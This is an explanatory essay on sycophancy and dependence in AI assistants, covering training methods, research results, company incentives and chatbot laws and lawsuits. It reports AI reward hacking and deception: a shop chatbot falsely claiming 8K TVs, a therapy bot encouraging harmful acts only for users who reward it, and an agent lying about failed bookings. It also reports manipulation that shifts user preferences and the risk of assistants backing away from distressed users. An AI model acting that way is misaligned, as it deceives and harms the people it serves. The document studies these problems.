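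The main experiment was a simulated shop. A customer needs a particular feature, for example a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three sets or none. The chatbot can see each set's features, but the customer has to ask. Her true score is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if she buys a set that lacks the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable set divided by the price she paid. When a simulated customer rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that sets had 8K resolution when none did. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulated the purchase and its result, and the customer then rated the chatbot. The true score rose, and the chatbot admitted that no set was suitable.

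Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the item was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that recorded only the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two.

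Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate. As long as the simulator does not see the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone. But a simulator that never predicts loneliness can't teach a model to avoid causing it. In the shop, the outcome was a fact about a television, whereas nobody can look up how a person will feel after six months with a warm assistant. The benefit also carried over only slightly to a general test of approval-seeking, on which the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained in hindsight 0.667 (lower is better).

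Two papers from 2026 also use hindsight, but with a much shorter wait. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains a model using the user's next message. For example, someone who asks for a yes or no and gets a paragraph will probably complain. The method compares how likely the model is to write each word of its response with and without seeing the complaint, then trains it away from the words that the complaint makes less likely. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* applies a similar idea to AI agents, using the result of each action to reassess that action. Both methods are practical because feedback comes soon after a response or action, but they would miss a problem that develops over three months while the user is delighted with every answer.

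### One verdict for hundreds of replies

Suppose a user has ten conversations a week, each with eight replies, for twelve weeks, and then answers one survey about her wellbeing. Suppose also that flattery in all 960 replies would lower her score by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the longer trials. If each reply contributes equally, one flattering reply lowers her score by about 0.0001 standard deviations. Her job, health and friends account for nearly all the rest of her score.

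Working out which of many earlier actions caused a result is called credit assignment. A company could avoid most of it by giving some people a flattering version and others a neutral one. It would need about 3,140 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But suppose flattery varies at random from reply to reply, as it might when one model serves everybody. Each person then gets about 480 flattering replies, give or take 15, and the trainer can learn only from those small differences. With β as the effect of one reply and Var(x) as the variance in the number of flattering replies, the number of people needed is:

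n = 7.84 / (β² × Var(x)) = 7.84 / ((0.1/960)² × 240) ≈ 3 million

That is 960 times as many people, and the model would learn only that flattery is bad on average, not which users needed reassurance and which needed an argument.

The delay is also a problem because companies update their models frequently, and results that took twelve weeks to arrive would often be about a model that users no longer had.

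*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to get more frequent feedback. Its example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's mixed romantic signals mean anything. Each reassuring reply is reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. The cheapest option is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how people felt about them later.

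A developer could train a second model to predict from the conversation so far how it will turn out, then reward each reply for the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 55% after one reply and falls to 40% after the next, the first reply earns 5 points and the second loses 15. The points add up to the overall change, so they spread the reward across the replies without changing which behaviour earns the most in total. The second model still has to learn from real outcomes, which are scarce. If the developer then stops collecting them and trains the assistant on the predictions alone, the second model becomes another reward model that the assistant can learn to exploit.

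### Rewarding the user the assistant has changed

Someone who judges advice months later knows more about its consequences, but the assistant has also had months to influence her. Training methods usually assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the assistant can change.

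In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the assistant would get by leaving him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him, given at least three rounds. Having Bob score every step in hindsight makes this worse, because the converted Bob also approves of the first step, so converting him scores higher even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues write that judging by a person's final preferences gives the system "carte blanche" to influence them.

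Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and all had flaws. If the original Bob is the judge, the assistant won't convert him, but it will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. A ban on changing his preferences at all would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only when every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant. In Bob's case, that allows the assistant to do nothing. No length of time is safe to optimise over either. Optimising over a short period misses the later harm of clickbait, and a long period gives manipulation more time to work.

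In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Users who still hold that belief six months later will probably rate the conversation highly again. The shop experiment avoided this problem because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the customer believes. Outcomes that don't depend on the user's beliefs are safer to train on than later satisfaction.

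In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward bad advice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for approval-seeking and toxic language did not change, because those tests contain few such users.

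Filtering the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In one setting, an assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the mix.

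All these users were simulated, and their conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. Their experiments are therefore a warning about user ratings, but it is still a prediction that months-long training would produce more manipulation.

About five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training GPT-4o provided a milder example with real users. More recent papers consider how to limit assistants' influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours training on individual preferences but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly moves users towards wants that suit its owner. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.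 These caps could also rule out helpful influence, since an assistant that talked someone out of a dangerous belief in one evening could exceed the limit on speed. The paper partly allows for this by letting the standard vary, so a teaching assistant might be compared with a human tutor.

To enforce a cap, a developer would also have to know how the person's preferences would have changed anyway. That is hard because current models are poor at noticing when preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on long simulated histories in which events such as a new job change what a user wants. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. The same team also tracked 160 people for 13 weeks around planned life events, which gives developers some data on ordinary change.

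### A chatbot that agrees with a perfectly rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether careful thinkers can also be misled in this way. The user in the model reasons perfectly, updating her beliefs by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. She starts out 50% confident that they are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion chosen at random according to her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up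 if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot flattered her and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

At first the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more reports for the false claim that vaccines are dangerous than against it make her 99% sure of the claim, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot flattered her every time. Even flattery in 10% of replies raised the rate significantly.

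They then restricted the chatbot to true statements, as a fact-checking filter might. Spirals became rarer but did not stop, because the chatbot could still choose which true statement to report. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. The model's settings imply a tipping point in the user's confidence, above which the next report is more likely to strengthen her false belief than weaken it.

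| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent evidence | True statements only |
|---|---|---|
| None | No tipping point | No tipping point |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

With the restriction, it therefore takes more bad luck for the user to reach the tipping point. Once she passes it, true statements will tend to strengthen her false belief.

The other fix was to warn the user that the chatbot might flatter her, and she estimated how often it did from its replies. Her risk of a spiral was much lower than without the warning at every level of flattery, but it was still significantly higher than her risk with the impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies flattered her. Beyond that the risk fell, because constant flattery is easy to spot, so she ignored the chatbot and stayed unsure. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor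 can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows his strategy.

The fixes worked less well together than one might expect. A warned user was more likely to spiral with a flattering assistant that said only true things than with one that made things up, probably because selectively chosen facts show fewer signs of bias. Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce approval-seeking itself.

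The model shows that spirals can happen without any error by the user, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The user in the model can consult only the chatbot, with no friends, newspapers or doctor. Real people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became less attached to their first opinions after talking to an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot. The model still weakens the case for hindsight ratings, because even an ideal reasoner can end up 99% sure of something false and grateful for the chatbot's help.

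### What current training can already reach

Developers can reduce some approval-seeking without waiting for outcomes. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sources of approval-seeking at three points. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt.

Raters favored the more agreeable response overall in three datasets of human comparisons, the kind of data developers use to train reward models. In a dataset made by paid workers, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because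 the user was right. But for false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored the less agreeable response. The choice of raters and the question they are asked seem to matter a great deal, and developers can change both.

The written instructions for AI judges were another source of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The guide for "social harmony" favoured responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 such guides, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for guides for the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random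 ones had mixed effects. Better guides are worth having, but most of this model's inappropriate agreement evidently had other causes.

The largest effect came after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. This is a problem for using memory to protect vulnerable users, because the same profile that lets an assistant know about a past eating disorder may also make it more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction, but the assistant needs the profile to correct the woman with the eating disorder.

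Without profiles, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Some developers have almost eliminated this failure in single replies, at least on this test, which supports the view that training can fix much of approval-seeking. However, the test used invented users and scored one reply at a time, so a model could pass it even if its user came to confide only in the model.

### Who decides what well-being means

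Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer, in addition to today's assistants, at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. In this mode, the user chooses whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks alongside her or challenges her. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, and she can overrule it.

They define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and they choose not to commit to one philosophical theory. But a training signal has to be a number, so whoever picks the measure largely decides what counts as well-being. They suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The same person can score well on one measure and badly on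 another. Someone who gives up a career to care for a parent, for example, might gain in meaning and lose in accomplishment, and a company would have to decide how to weigh the two.

General questionnaires may also miss the harm. The friendly assistant in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased users' attachment without detectably changing their emotional health scores, so training on those scores would have done almost nothing to make it less friendly. Users also fill in the questionnaire after weeks of talking with the assistant, so it could raise their scores by changing how they judge their lives.

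Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by giving people a choice, and they accept that defaults and labels can still steer that choice. But as with optional learning modes, the people who choose to be challenged may be those who need it least.

Still, Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-up surveys to evaluate models first, and to train them only once researchers have validated the measures. That order seems right, because a few thousand people are enough to compare two finished versions of an assistant, and the assistant has far less opportunity to learn to influence the answers than it would in training. A company that picked the best-scoring version release after release would still drift towards whatever raises the score, as it can with return visits. It could slow that drift by including outcomes that an assistant can't easily change just by persuading people,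 such as scores on a test taken without AI.

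## Changing business incentives and legal duties

Following users for months can show that a release did harm, but someone has to be able and willing to act on the result. Some remedies therefore target the company instead of the model, by changing who can stop a release, how the company earns money and what it can be held legally liable for.

### A veto over releases

Under a release veto, a company chooses a measure of user welfare, sets a limit in advance, and gives someone the power to stop any version that crosses it, even if the A/B results look good. OpenAI promised something close to this after April 2025. The earlier example of drift can be used to estimate how much effect such a rule could have.

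In that example, releasing the best-scoring of five candidates each time made the assistant 2.9 standard deviations more agreeable after five releases. Suppose the company rejects any candidate that is more than one standard deviation more agreeable than the current model. This rule blocks about one candidate in six. On the same assumptions, the average shift after five releases falls from 2.9 to about 0.2, and the company loses roughly a quarter of the improvement it would otherwise have made on its metric.

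Correcting the metric for agreeableness removed the drift entirely, with a smaller loss of only 13%. But the correction depends on an estimate of how strongly the metric rewards agreeableness, and the team that owns the metric would probably make that estimate. A veto is easier to audit, because an outsider only has to check whether the released version was over the limit.

Both figures are for a perfect test of agreeableness, which a developer can at least approximate in a few days. Dependence takes months to measure, and the important choice in testing for it is who has to prove what. In the earlier example, a trial of 2,000 people had about a 7% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of users who had tried to cut down and failed. If the company releases each version unless such a trial shows harm, it will release about 93 of every 100 versions that do this much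 harm.

The company could instead release a version only if the trial rules out a rise of 0.2 points. A small trial would then block almost every version, including harmless ones. To have an 80% chance of clearing a version that made no difference, the company would need about 39,000 people in each group, which few start-ups could manage.

Because the next update would be ready before a three-month trial ended, the company might instead release a version widely, keep a holdout group on the old one, and let the veto holder withdraw the new version later. By then some users will have grown attached to the new version, so withdrawing it would cause some of the harm that an early veto would have prevented.

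A release veto mainly helps with approval-seeking caused by choosing releases on commercial metrics. It helps with dependence if the company waits for the results before release, and with skill loss only if someone tests users without the assistant. It does little about hidden user context, because advice that injures one user in a thousand barely changes the averages a veto holder would review.

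### The duty of loyalty

The person with the veto also needs to be free to use it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) borrows an answer from the law on trustees, company directors and other fiduciaries, who have discretion over interests that someone else cannot adequately protect alone.

Lange starts from three facts about long-term use of an assistant. Developers control its personality, its memory and when it intervenes. Users cannot inspect the training or the tests behind those choices. And users come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it and adapt it to themselves. Lange argues that the developer becomes a fiduciary by also undertaking to act in the user's interest, which it does by designing a product that seems attentive and concerned and so invites trust. This undertaking is necessary because the three facts are not enough on their own, since an employer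 also has discretion over employees without being their fiduciary. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such an undertaking even when the contract denies it.

Lange argues that whether an assistant's maker counts as a trustee depends on how the user's relationship with the assistant develops. This answers the objection that plenty of products have a friendly manner and nobody thinks their makers are trustees. The relationship easily qualifies if the assistant was built for emotional support, or if somebody has used a general-purpose one for months and entrusted it with her personal history. Asking a single question about a train timetable probably isn't enough.

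Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's, but it allows profit and the use of some metrics. A signal that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict. A satisfaction score measures benefit imperfectly, and relying on it is at first a matter of competence. Relying on it becomes disloyal when the company knows the score is misleading and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue clearly create a conflict, because they connect decisions about how the assistant treats users to what the company earns.

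The duty also applies before anyone is hurt. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business has breached her duty even if the investment does well. This matters for dependence because it is hard to prove that an assistant caused a particular person's harm.

Fiduciary law deals with a conflict in order of preference:

1. Eliminate it, if that is possible.
2. If it isn't, neutralise it, so that it doesn't influence the decision.
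3. If that fails too, stop the activity.

Lange proposes four measures to neutralise the influence of a company's business incentives. The company would separate the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that decide on training, evaluation and intervention thresholds. Independent reviewers would check training and tests against users' interests. The company would also record its reasons for each decision that affects users and name a person accountable for it.

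The separation is the most concrete of these measures, and it might have changed OpenAI's decision in April 2025. But both teams would still report to the same chief executive and probably hold the same shares. The deeper difficulty, according to Lange, is that a commercial assistant's engagement metric is harder to remove than a financial adviser's commission. The commission is distinct from the advice, so a firm can remove it and keep the adviser. But the engagement metric is closely tied to what the company optimises, and current methods struggle to separate the two. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, can be a training signal for one team and a performance figure for the other. Lange therefore makes the four measures conditional on engineering progress.

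Without that progress, the conflicted activity must stop, which could mean that the company stops using retention to choose between versions or, more drastically, that it stops selling the assistant. Few companies would agree to stop selling it, and none would have to, because Lange offers ethical criteria for institutions, not a legal remedy.

Lawyers have argued over a broader version of this idea, which would make all digital platforms "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the conflict is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty at scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duties to extended use of assistants and proposing them alongside regulation and competition policy. This answers the third objection better than the first two. Lange also concedes that a company might adopt the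 measures for show and leave the conflict intact.

The duty of loyalty targets metric-driven approval-seeking, and dependence where the wish to retain users encourages it. It does not help the student who asks for the answer and gets it, because her wish and the company's interest coincide without any disloyal decision. The duty of care covers more because it obliges a developer to find out about harms that build up where users can't see them. A company that could have detected such a pattern and chose not to look is in breach. An architecture that protects users' privacy is a legitimate limit on this duty, but choosing one so that the developer never learns of the harm is an evasion. Lange would have reviewers examine the company's documented reasons to distinguish the two.

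### What one more hour of use is worth

A company could remove part of the conflict instead of managing it, by earning money in a way that doesn't depend on how long people talk. The value to the company of one extra hour of use is roughly:

V = r − c + q × S

Here r is the direct revenue from the hour, c is the cost of running the model for that hour, q is how much the hour raises the chance that the customer renews, and S is the value of a renewal. The table uses invented prices, with c at 5 cents.

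| Revenue model | Direct income from the hour (r) | Result before renewals (r − c) | Who decides on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 12 cents | +7 cents | The user, by coming back |
| Metered use | 15 cents | +10 cents | The user, who sees the bill |
| Flat subscription, $20 a month | 0 | −5 cents | The user |
| Employer contract, fixed price per person | 0 | −5 cents | The employer |

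A company that relies on advertising earns more when users spend longer with its assistant, whether or not that time helps them. Metered pricing creates the same incentive and also rewards long answers, but users who pay for each answer have a reason to notice when the answers don't help.

A flat subscription gives a company less reason to lengthen sessions, because its ideal customer pays every month and hardly opens the app. The company still has a reason to cultivate attachment, which can make customers more likely to renew. If a renewal is worth one more month, or $20, an extra hour of use covers its cost once it raises the chance of renewal by 0.25 percentage points. If a customer who renews stays for six months, the threshold is about 0.04 points. In the four-week trial of friendly assistants, people became sadder to lose the assistant even as they enjoyed it less, and people like that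 are likely to renew.

When an employer buys the software, the vendor's income no longer depends directly on pleasing the user. An employer gains nothing when the software flatters its staff, though it may still ask them whether they like the tool. This is also the only arrangement that could address skill loss, because the buyer can require hints instead of answers, or regular tests without AI, and the vendor won't lose the sale when a student finds hints annoying. Schools have an obvious reason to require these measures, but employers have a weaker one, since average results hide the loss and staff may leave before it shows. None of the four models addresses hidden user context, except that an injured customer may cancel.

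These arguments are based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of assistants. A good test would compare the behaviour of one company's assistant under two revenue models. Indirect evidence suggests that the revenue model is at most part of the explanation. ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models from eight companies, and all of them leaned towards the user's side. Lange notes that training on human ratings produces approval-seeking whatever the company's business model, and that the business model then gives the company a further reason to keep it. The simulated market in which models learned to win customers doesn't settle the question either, because it rewarded sales rather than hours of use.

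The spread of advertising may provide a better test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after ads reach a country, though the model will probably change in the meantime.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

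California enacted its first companion chatbot law in October 2025. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. ChatGPT helps with spreadsheets but also has other uses, so the law probably covers it. Built In, a technology news site, interprets the law the same way.

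New York's law, in place since November 2025, is narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. The section exempts systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A companion app such as Replika clearly fits the definition. A general-purpose assistant that waits for the user to bring up her feelings may not, although far more people in the British survey used general-purpose assistants for company than used dedicated apps.

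California and New York impose a similar core duty on operators. In California, an operator needs a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires the same kind of referral, and reasonable efforts to detect when users express such thoughts. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. Judging by the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, that notice probably won't do much against flattery.

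Anyone injured by a violation of California's 2025 AI companion law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

Peart and colleagues point out that both duties begin with an explicit statement, so distress that a user reveals gradually never triggers them. They cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. A company could comply fully with either law and still miss the implicit expressions. California's reporting rule has the same gap. From July 2027 operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count won't include users whose distress the chatbot never detected.

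Some laws already address patterns of behaviour. In England and Wales, controlling a partner becomes a crime when the behaviour is repeated or continuous. Support workers also use a domestic abuse checklist, and they normally refer a case to a panel of several agencies when 14 answers are "yes". A chatbot law could similarly require a check for warning signs across a whole conversation, but any threshold would produce false alarms, and somebody would have to test how many.

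### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). It goes much further than the earlier laws, but almost entirely for users under 18.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, document the assessment and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from doing a list of things to a child. These include:

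- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to have feelings, or a special understanding of the child
- asking for purchases as the price of keeping the relationship going

By default, the operator must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations for children, and limit them to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Chatbots may not show children advertising that uses personal information from their chats.

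Several of these rules address failures that filters don't catch well. The ban on flattery directly addresses approval-seeking, but a company can still choose which versions to release based on how often users return. The time limits address heavy use, but they apply to each operator separately, so a child who has used up two hours on one service can open another.

The law treats hidden user context less consistently. Turning off memory would hide a child's eating disorder from the assistant, but the law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, so an operator can apparently still store that fact. The law also forbids encouraging disordered eating. But psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", a standard that is poorly suited to advice that hurts one unusually vulnerable child. The list of harms omits skill loss,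 and the law exempts chatbots that universities provide only for education or that employers provide only for work, where skill loss is most likely to matter.

The risk assessment is the closest these laws come to a release veto, but an operator that finds a risk only has to take reasonable steps to reduce it, and nobody outside has to approve the release. Much also depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that materially changes functionality or performance. Engineers who add a new reward signal that makes a model more flattering might not consider it a substantial modification.

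Independent audits put some pressure on operators. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators need a first audit by January 2029, or before launch for later products. They then need another every two years and before any substantial change that raises the risk to children. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but only for violations of some duties. They could sue because a chatbot flattered a child into serious emotional harm, for example, but not because the company skipped its risk assessment.

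The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. It also removes the 2025 rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Children in California therefore appear to lose those protections six months before most of the new duties start.

### The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act

European law can cover adults as well. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being,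 and undergo independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

The term "search engine" may not cover all of ChatGPT, which the Commission calls a "hybrid service" because it can answer by searching the web. OpenAI counts about 159 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, but dependence and flattery mostly arise in ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it remains to be seen whether the chat function will come under the same duties. They see a case that it is a "related system", which the risk assessment must cover. They also mention a precedent that points the other way, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could assess in detail how ChatGPT ranks news sources without assessing the risks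 to people who confide in it every night.

The Act also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. Others may collect whatever is public on the interface. Vetted access matters more here because private conversations and A/B results aren't public. A university could use it to request the totals from a long-running comparison of two versions, a kind of monitoring that companies now do alone, if at all. Vermeulen and Lemoine do not settle whether a request could cover internal tests of unreleased versions, and OpenAI would have good reason to resist one that did. In the nearest example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites.

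The Act addresses systemic risk, so it suits harms that appear as patterns across many users, such as dependence and approval-seeking. Injuries resulting from hidden user context would count only if they added up to such a pattern. The Act has no separate category for skill loss.

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its narrow definitions, as Peart and colleagues explain. If Parliament closed that gap, the Act would require services to deal with content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. Filters already handle those explicit cases best, and the Act would still not cover dependence that develops slowly. Britain also regulates some digital mental health products as medical devices, depending on their intended purpose. But two thirds of the British adults who told Mental Health UK that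 they use chatbots for their wellbeing were using general-purpose ones.

### The lawsuits

Some families in the United States are suing AI companies rather than waiting for regulators to act. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used. Adam's Law, which OpenAI publicly supported, is named after him. Other suits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI allege that their assistants reinforced delusions, encouraged emotional dependence or contributed to deaths. A court would have to test these allegations before they could be treated as findings.

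Suits like these commonly claim a design defect, a theory from product liability. The plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, that a safer design was feasible, and that the defect caused the injury. The theory fits an assistant because it focuses less on any one sentence than on design choices, such as what the model remembers, how it reacts after hours of conversation, and when it stops a task to address a danger. It may also help the plaintiff avoid the defences that the First Amendment protects the assistant's words as speech and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields the company, as it shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

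Courts had decided little of this by the end of 2025. Peart and colleagues report that a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that the assistant's output was protected speech. That removed one obstacle for the family, but the judge did not decide whether the product was defective or had caused a death. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers text that an AI system writes. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families over teenagers' suicides. Because settlements end cases without a verdict, these leave the design-defect theory untested and do not establish what caused the deaths.

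Lawsuits against social media companies are further along. Meta and YouTube lost an addiction suit in Los Angeles in 2026. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to resolve a case that many states had brought over harmful features it designed. It also agreed to limit teenagers' time, mute their notifications at certain hours and let them turn off autoplay. Liability can change a product's design, at least when the sums are that large and the plaintiffs are state governments. Cases over assistants could be harder to win, because a family has to separate the effect of a conversation from everything else in a person's life.

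Liability also deters companies only to the extent that the people they harm can sue and win. Suppose a more flattering version of an assistant earns a company an extra $10 million and harms 1,000 people by $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. If 2% of those people sue and win full compensation, the company pays $2 million and is still $8 million better off. More than 10% would have to win before the flattering version lost money. The share who win might be even lower for dependence, since few people keep proof of how months of conversation affected them, and it is probably close to zero for lost skills.

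The cases that reach court tend to involve explicit conversations about suicide, with a transcript. A cautious company will respond by handling those conversations better, which is good. It may also have its assistant back away from anyone who sounds sad, since people don't sue over missing a conversation that would have helped them.

| Legal remedy | Hidden user context | Dependence | Skill loss | Metric-driven approval-seeking |
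|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law and New York's law | Only once the user states the danger | Barely, through notices | No | No |
| Adam's Law (children) | Partly, through age checks and stored safety facts | Yes, through time limits and conduct rules | No | Flattery, but not the retention targets behind it |
| Digital Services Act | Only as a pattern across many users | Yes, if it covers the chat function | Unlikely | Yes, on the same condition |
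| Design-defect suits | If a safer design would have asked | Severe cases with records | Very unlikely | Severe cases, where documents show the choice |

### Paternalism

One objection to many of these remedies is that they let somebody else decide how an adult's assistant should treat her. Lange takes this objection further than most people who make it. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. It expects to lose money, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. The developer has met its duties of loyalty and candour, but in Lange's view it still breaches its duty of good faith, because people signed up for an assistant and not for the developer's idea of a good life, even if that idea is right.

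Taken literally, the argument would rule out some of the best fixes for a flattering model. Lange allows changes that the law requires or that protect children and third parties. When a developer acts on its own view of users' welfare, Lange asks for stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. But someone sliding into a delusion might well choose the agreeable setting. Lange admits that deciding whether a user can't see her own situation or simply disagrees is a matter of judgment, and would let independent reviewers check that judgment.

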